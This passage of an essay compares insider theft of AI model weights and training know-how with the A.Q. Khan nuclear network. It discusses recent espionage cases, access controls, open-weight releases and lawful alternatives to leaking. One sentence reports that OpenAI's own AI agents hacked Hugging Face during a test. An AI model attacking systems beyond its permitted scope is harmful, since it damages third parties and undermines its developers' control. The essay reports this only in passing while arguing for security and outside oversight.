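In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage part on 20 August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison. That was twice the top of the standard range, which Chhabria thought too low for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the American government sanctioned five Chinese entities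 connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft tied to ex-Google*).

Ding meant to use Google's secrets in China, but that did not make him an agent of the Chinese state. It is similarly unclear whether Khan was already working for Pakistan in his first years in the Netherlands.

Another case is still before the courts, and the defendant is presumed innocent. On 9 October 2026 federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. A court filing also describes regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). His lawyer points out that the charge concerns recording, and that prosecutors have not accused him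 of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government (The National, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’*, 2026). OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data (The Free Press Journal, *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*).

Neither Ding nor Alfozan looks like the kind of person Hendrycks and colleagues fear, one who leaks out of conviction. Ding wanted a business, and nobody has proved anything about Alfozan. Most evidence of leaks out of conviction comes from older cases such as Hall's.

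### Drawings and weights

Khan left the Netherlands with drawings and a list of suppliers. Pakistan still had to buy or make every part, and it needed about two years, a lot of money and much foreign help to enrich any uranium. Someone who steals an AI model's weights has the finished product. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that governments approve advanced models before companies train them, calls possession of the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) is more cautious. It describes weights as the combined result of computing power, data and design work, and expects that in some cases a thief could use the full model at a tiny fraction of the cost of training it.

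Someone who steals a large AI model still needs specialised chips to run it, and a data centre full of them to run thousands of copies at once. For this reason Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, by licensing sales, recording where each chip is and inspecting data centres. The plan makes sense, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. But chips are a weaker barrier than centrifuge parts were. Rotors of URENCO's design had no use except enriching uranium, and the network never delivered the ones for Libya's P-2 machines. Thousands of firms buy AI chips for lawful work, and any of those firms could use them to run a stolen model.

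Stolen weights also go out of date faster than stolen centrifuge drawings. URENCO had given up the P-1's parent design before Khan took it, yet the Iranian copy was Iran's main centrifuge for years, because the physics of separating uranium does not change. In AI, the leading developers keep advancing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power its makers used.

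Companies that publish their weights are also close behind the leading developers. Moonshot, a Chinese company, says its open model Kimi K3 still trails the best models from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic but does better than some of their advanced models at rebuilding software from scratch, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. These are Moonshot's claims about its own product, but if they are even roughly right, weights stolen from a leading developer might put a rival only briefly ahead of what it could download for free.

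The fast pace of AI lowers the value of stolen weights to a rival state more than it lowers the danger from terrorists. A government that wants to lead in AI loses interest in an old model once its rivals have better ones. But a model that can help a terrorist with a pathogen today will still be able to in ten years, even if newer models are better.

The nuclear comparison fails most clearly when it comes to recalling what has leaked. Once American aircraft had removed Libya's most sensitive equipment, Libya could no longer use it. Inspectors can also weigh uranium and notice when some is missing. *Weights Proliferation* (2026), a short online note on the regulation of computing power, points out that weights are information, which anyone can copy for free, so there is no quantity to check. Khan's network had begun to raise the same difficulty when its members copied centrifuge designs onto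 CDs, but nobody could enrich uranium with the designs alone. Governments could still seize the machines and interrupt the supply of parts after the designs had leaked. A similar strategy for AI would have to concentrate on the chips.

### Publishing, passing on and selling

Hall gave nuclear secrets to one government, while Khan gave them first to Pakistan and then sold them to several others. The person Hendrycks and colleagues describe would give an AI model's weights to everyone at once. These acts would have different consequences, and writers on AI disagree about which is worst.

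*Certified Safe* treats the theft of a highly capable American model by a foreign state as the largest risk, and calls it potentially "disastrous" because of the American lead in AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think publishing a model may be a far greater threat, at least if the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists are much more likely than a great power to use a biological weapon. They would guard weights against criminals, terrorists and ideological insiders, but consider it implausible to keep out the most capable governments. They argue that trying could take years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

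Much of this disagreement is about whether other states should be allowed to have equally good AI. For someone who wants the United States to stay ahead, theft by China is the worst outcome. Someone who mainly fears mass murder by small groups can accept a few well-armed governments that watch each other. Kenneth Waltz reasoned similarly about nuclear weapons, although he was more willing than Hendrycks and colleagues to let weak states have them.

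Khan's career is evidence against the assumption that a state will keep what it steals to itself, which is part of the calmer view of theft by states. Pakistan received URENCO's designs in 1975, and by 1987 Khan, its leading enrichment scientist, was selling them. Clary called this the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Study of the AQ Khan Network*. Pakistan's leaders wanted the bomb for Pakistan, and most had no plan to arm Libya. A government that stole an AI model's weights would likewise have to trust everyone it gave a copy. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise a related problem with AI chips and want the United States to encourage China to guard its own.

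Model weights are harder to sell than centrifuge technology was. Khan could sell the same drawings to Iran and to Libya because neither could do much with them alone. The Iranians kept coming back to his associates for help. A buyer of weights gets a complete working copy and could resell it the next day in competition with the original seller. A quiet trade would still be possible, because a buyer who wants an advantage has no reason to share it. But the trade would be unstable, because a single careless or greedy buyer could make the weights public.

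### Training know-how

Khan repeatedly sold scarce skill in the form of parts, advice and introductions to suppliers. In AI the closer equivalent is knowing how to train a model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this kind of knowledge "algorithmic insights", meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They contrast it with weights, which a thief can use at once but which are only one model. Someone who learns how the model was made can apply the method to later models. Their example is the use of human feedback to make language models more helpful. A thief who had learned this technique before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but could have improved every model he trained afterwards.

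On this view, model weights resemble the weapon-grade uranium that Khan said China gave Pakistan. Pakistan could have used that uranium in bombs without learning how to enrich it. But unlike uranium, which a bomb uses up, weights can be run indefinitely and on many computers at once.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a stolen training method is of little use to someone without computing power, data and good engineers. Khan's customers differed in the same way. North Korea, which had experienced weapons staff, gained far more than Libya, which paid the most. The researchers also suggest that a thief who cannot use an insight might sell it to someone who can. This is the closest parallel to Khan's business, and it would suit a middleman like Tahir, who only needed to know who wanted what.

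A lawful trade in such knowledge already exists. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) observed that leading developers had become reluctant to publish details of their models, so methods for using computing power more efficiently were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. Most of them take no documents and break no law, but they take their tacit knowledge with them. Someone who had organised several very large training runs could advise one client after another, including governments, and each would still need his help when something went wrong.

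The parallel has limits. Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are simple enough to explain in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Once someone has passed on such an idea, they have nothing left to sell. Others also discover many of these ideas independently, sometimes within weeks, whereas Khan's designs kept their value for decades.

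Rivals may also catch up without theft. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published models that came close to leading American ones on several tests, reportedly with about a tenth of the computing power or less. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's methods in part. They also warn that the $5.6 million cost it published covered only the final training run, and that analysts put its hardware spending at well over $500 million. Kemp's argument about centrifuges applies here, since a determined state with good engineers may not need a leak. If so, guarding secrets provides a lead of uncertain length, and governments would have to put that time to use.

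### Access, warnings and protectors

FDO hired Khan in 1972 to work on metals, and by the autumn of 1974 he was translating the German partner's secret designs. The Indian Express reported, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, that anyone with access to the company's main code repository could also see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work elsewhere under strict controls, and that the repository does not contain model weights. The repository's size used to give some protection, because an intruder would have struggled to find anything in it, but AI agents can now search it quickly.

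The usual remedy is to give people access only to what their job requires. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend this for model weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues build their security plan around separating people, information and systems. The US National Security Agency went further after its contractor Edward Snowden leaked its secrets in 2013. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, it began to monitor trusted staff for unusual behaviour and to require two authorised people to approve sensitive decisions. Requiring two people's approval would have made it much harder for Khan to work alone among the German papers.

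Such rules can make research harder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies could adopt the lower levels of protection with little trouble, but that the highest would change how researchers work, travel and talk to each other, and might need government help. AI research grew out of universities, where people discuss their work openly, and companies use that openness to attract staff. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". FDO also had work to finish when it had Khan translate centrifuge documents.

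Excluding foreigners would be a simpler rule, but nationality is a poor guide to conviction, which is what would motivate the insider Hendrycks and colleagues worry about. URENCO's restriction on nationality would probably have stopped Khan had FDO obeyed it, but excluding foreigners would not have kept out Hall or Snowden, who were both Americans. In AI, the rule would also shut out much of the talent. Hendrycks and colleagues say that Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies.

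Dutch officials did not stop Khan from leaving in 1975, although Veerman and others had raised the alarm. OpenAI's staff also took their concerns to senior managers and the board for years, some of them before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some came away believing that the company cared more about keeping up with its competitors than about their concerns. In 2023 a researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some directors after an outsider broke into the company's internal messages and took details of its GPT-4 model.

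These accounts come largely from unnamed current and former employees, and nobody has shown that China took anything. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, after its own AI agents had hacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test and outside researchers had entered some of OpenAI's internal systems. The Dutch similarly took the danger seriously only after Pakistan's plant had made it public.

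Khan had a government that needed him, which no known AI insider has had. Bhutto gave him his own laboratory, Zia shielded it from scrutiny, and Musharraf let him keep his foreign contacts even after dismissing him. Without Bhutto, Khan would have been an engineer with some stolen drawings, which is roughly what Ding was with his start-up. A state with large data centres could do much more for a defecting AI researcher. If the approach to Alfozan happened as prosecutors describe, people with money and connections are looking for AI insiders.

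The threat may also come from the top of an organisation. Most plans against insiders assume that loyal managers watch less reliable staff. At Kahuta the security officers answered to Khan, so no rule about employees could have stopped him from selling. An AI company would have the same weakness if its founder or chief executive decided to pass its technology to a friendly government. Two-person approval works only when the second person can refuse the first, which in practice means somebody outside the company must be able to check.

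### The danger of concentrated control

People who want AI weights closely guarded must still answer Hall's worry about who ends up holding them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a country that alone possessed AI far better than humans at nearly everything might overwhelm the rest of the world as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. Such AI might also support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". They reject the idea of an American project to win a monopoly, partly because they expect rivals to sabotage it. To counter a bid for monopoly, they would rely on threats from other states rather than leaks by employees.

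Others see openness itself as the protection. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker Nvidia, published a letter urging governments not to ban open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They conceded that the models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need AI as good as the attackers have. The attack on Hugging Face gave them an example, because safety restrictions in closed models blocked the company's investigation and it turned to open ones. According to The Geek's *Mistral выпустила Le Chonk с триллионом параметров и открытыми весами*, the French developer Mistral makes a more political point about its open model Le Chonk, stressing that nobody can centrally switch off access to it.

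Many of the companies that signed have something to gain. Nvidia sells the chips on which open models run, and Mistral's business depends on customers who distrust American suppliers. Their argument may still be right. One argument against it is that a developer can watch how people use a closed model. Anthropic recently banned accounts that had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it could do so only because the models run on computers it controls. Another is that users can remove the safety restrictions from open models.

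No company or country now has a strict monopoly on AI. Several companies in at least two rival countries have strong models, and people anywhere can download capable ones. An insider who leaked in 2026 would reduce a lead, much as Khan's theft reduced India's. The argument for leaking would become stronger if one company or government pulled far ahead and shut others out. But even then the leaker would have to judge every recipient correctly. Khan could have chosen his customers more carefully, while a person who publishes weights makes them available to everyone, including the people he would least want to have them.

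### Lawful alternatives

Someone who thinks control of AI is too concentrated has more options than Khan or Hall had. Developers can release their own weights, as Meta did after LLaMA and as Mistral and Moonshot do now. An employee can argue for this inside the company or go to work for one that already does it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* proposes that developers release models in stages, according to how risky each has proved to be. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist. The two proposals are compatible, and under both, testing comes before the decision to release, and whoever makes that decision is accountable for it. The developer may still judge badly, and a lawful release can't be undone any more than a leak can.

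Whistleblowers can reveal wrongdoing without handing over the technology. Veerman gave Khan's letters to the Dutch security service without publishing any centrifuge drawings. An employee of an AI company who believes that managers are hiding a danger, or helping a government abuse its power, could likewise tell a regulator, legislator or journalist without leaking the model's weights. California passed a law in 2025 that protects some employees of the largest developers when they report catastrophic risks. Such protection also matters for security, because people who think nobody will listen have more reason to act alone.

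Governments can also share oversight. URENCO's three owners watched one another, which gave some assurance that West Germany was not building a bomb, but it did not stop Khan. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections of AI projects by rival states, perhaps using AI systems that would report only whether a project was keeping to agreed limits. They note that an international consortium to develop AI jointly has attracted less interest from policymakers. Public pressure is another route. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a second open letter, from the summer of 2026, that called for control over the pace of AI development.

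A leaker could object that all these routes depend on the people who hold the power. Companies can stop releasing weights, regulators can ignore complaints, and governments can refuse inspection. Pakistan made a similar objection when France cancelled its plutonium plant. The objection is weak for now, because companies are publishing strong models and most of the industry's largest firms are lobbying to keep that legal. It would be stronger if governments banned open models while a few companies kept the best systems private. The people who want the tightest controls on weights therefore also have the most reason to make outside oversight work.
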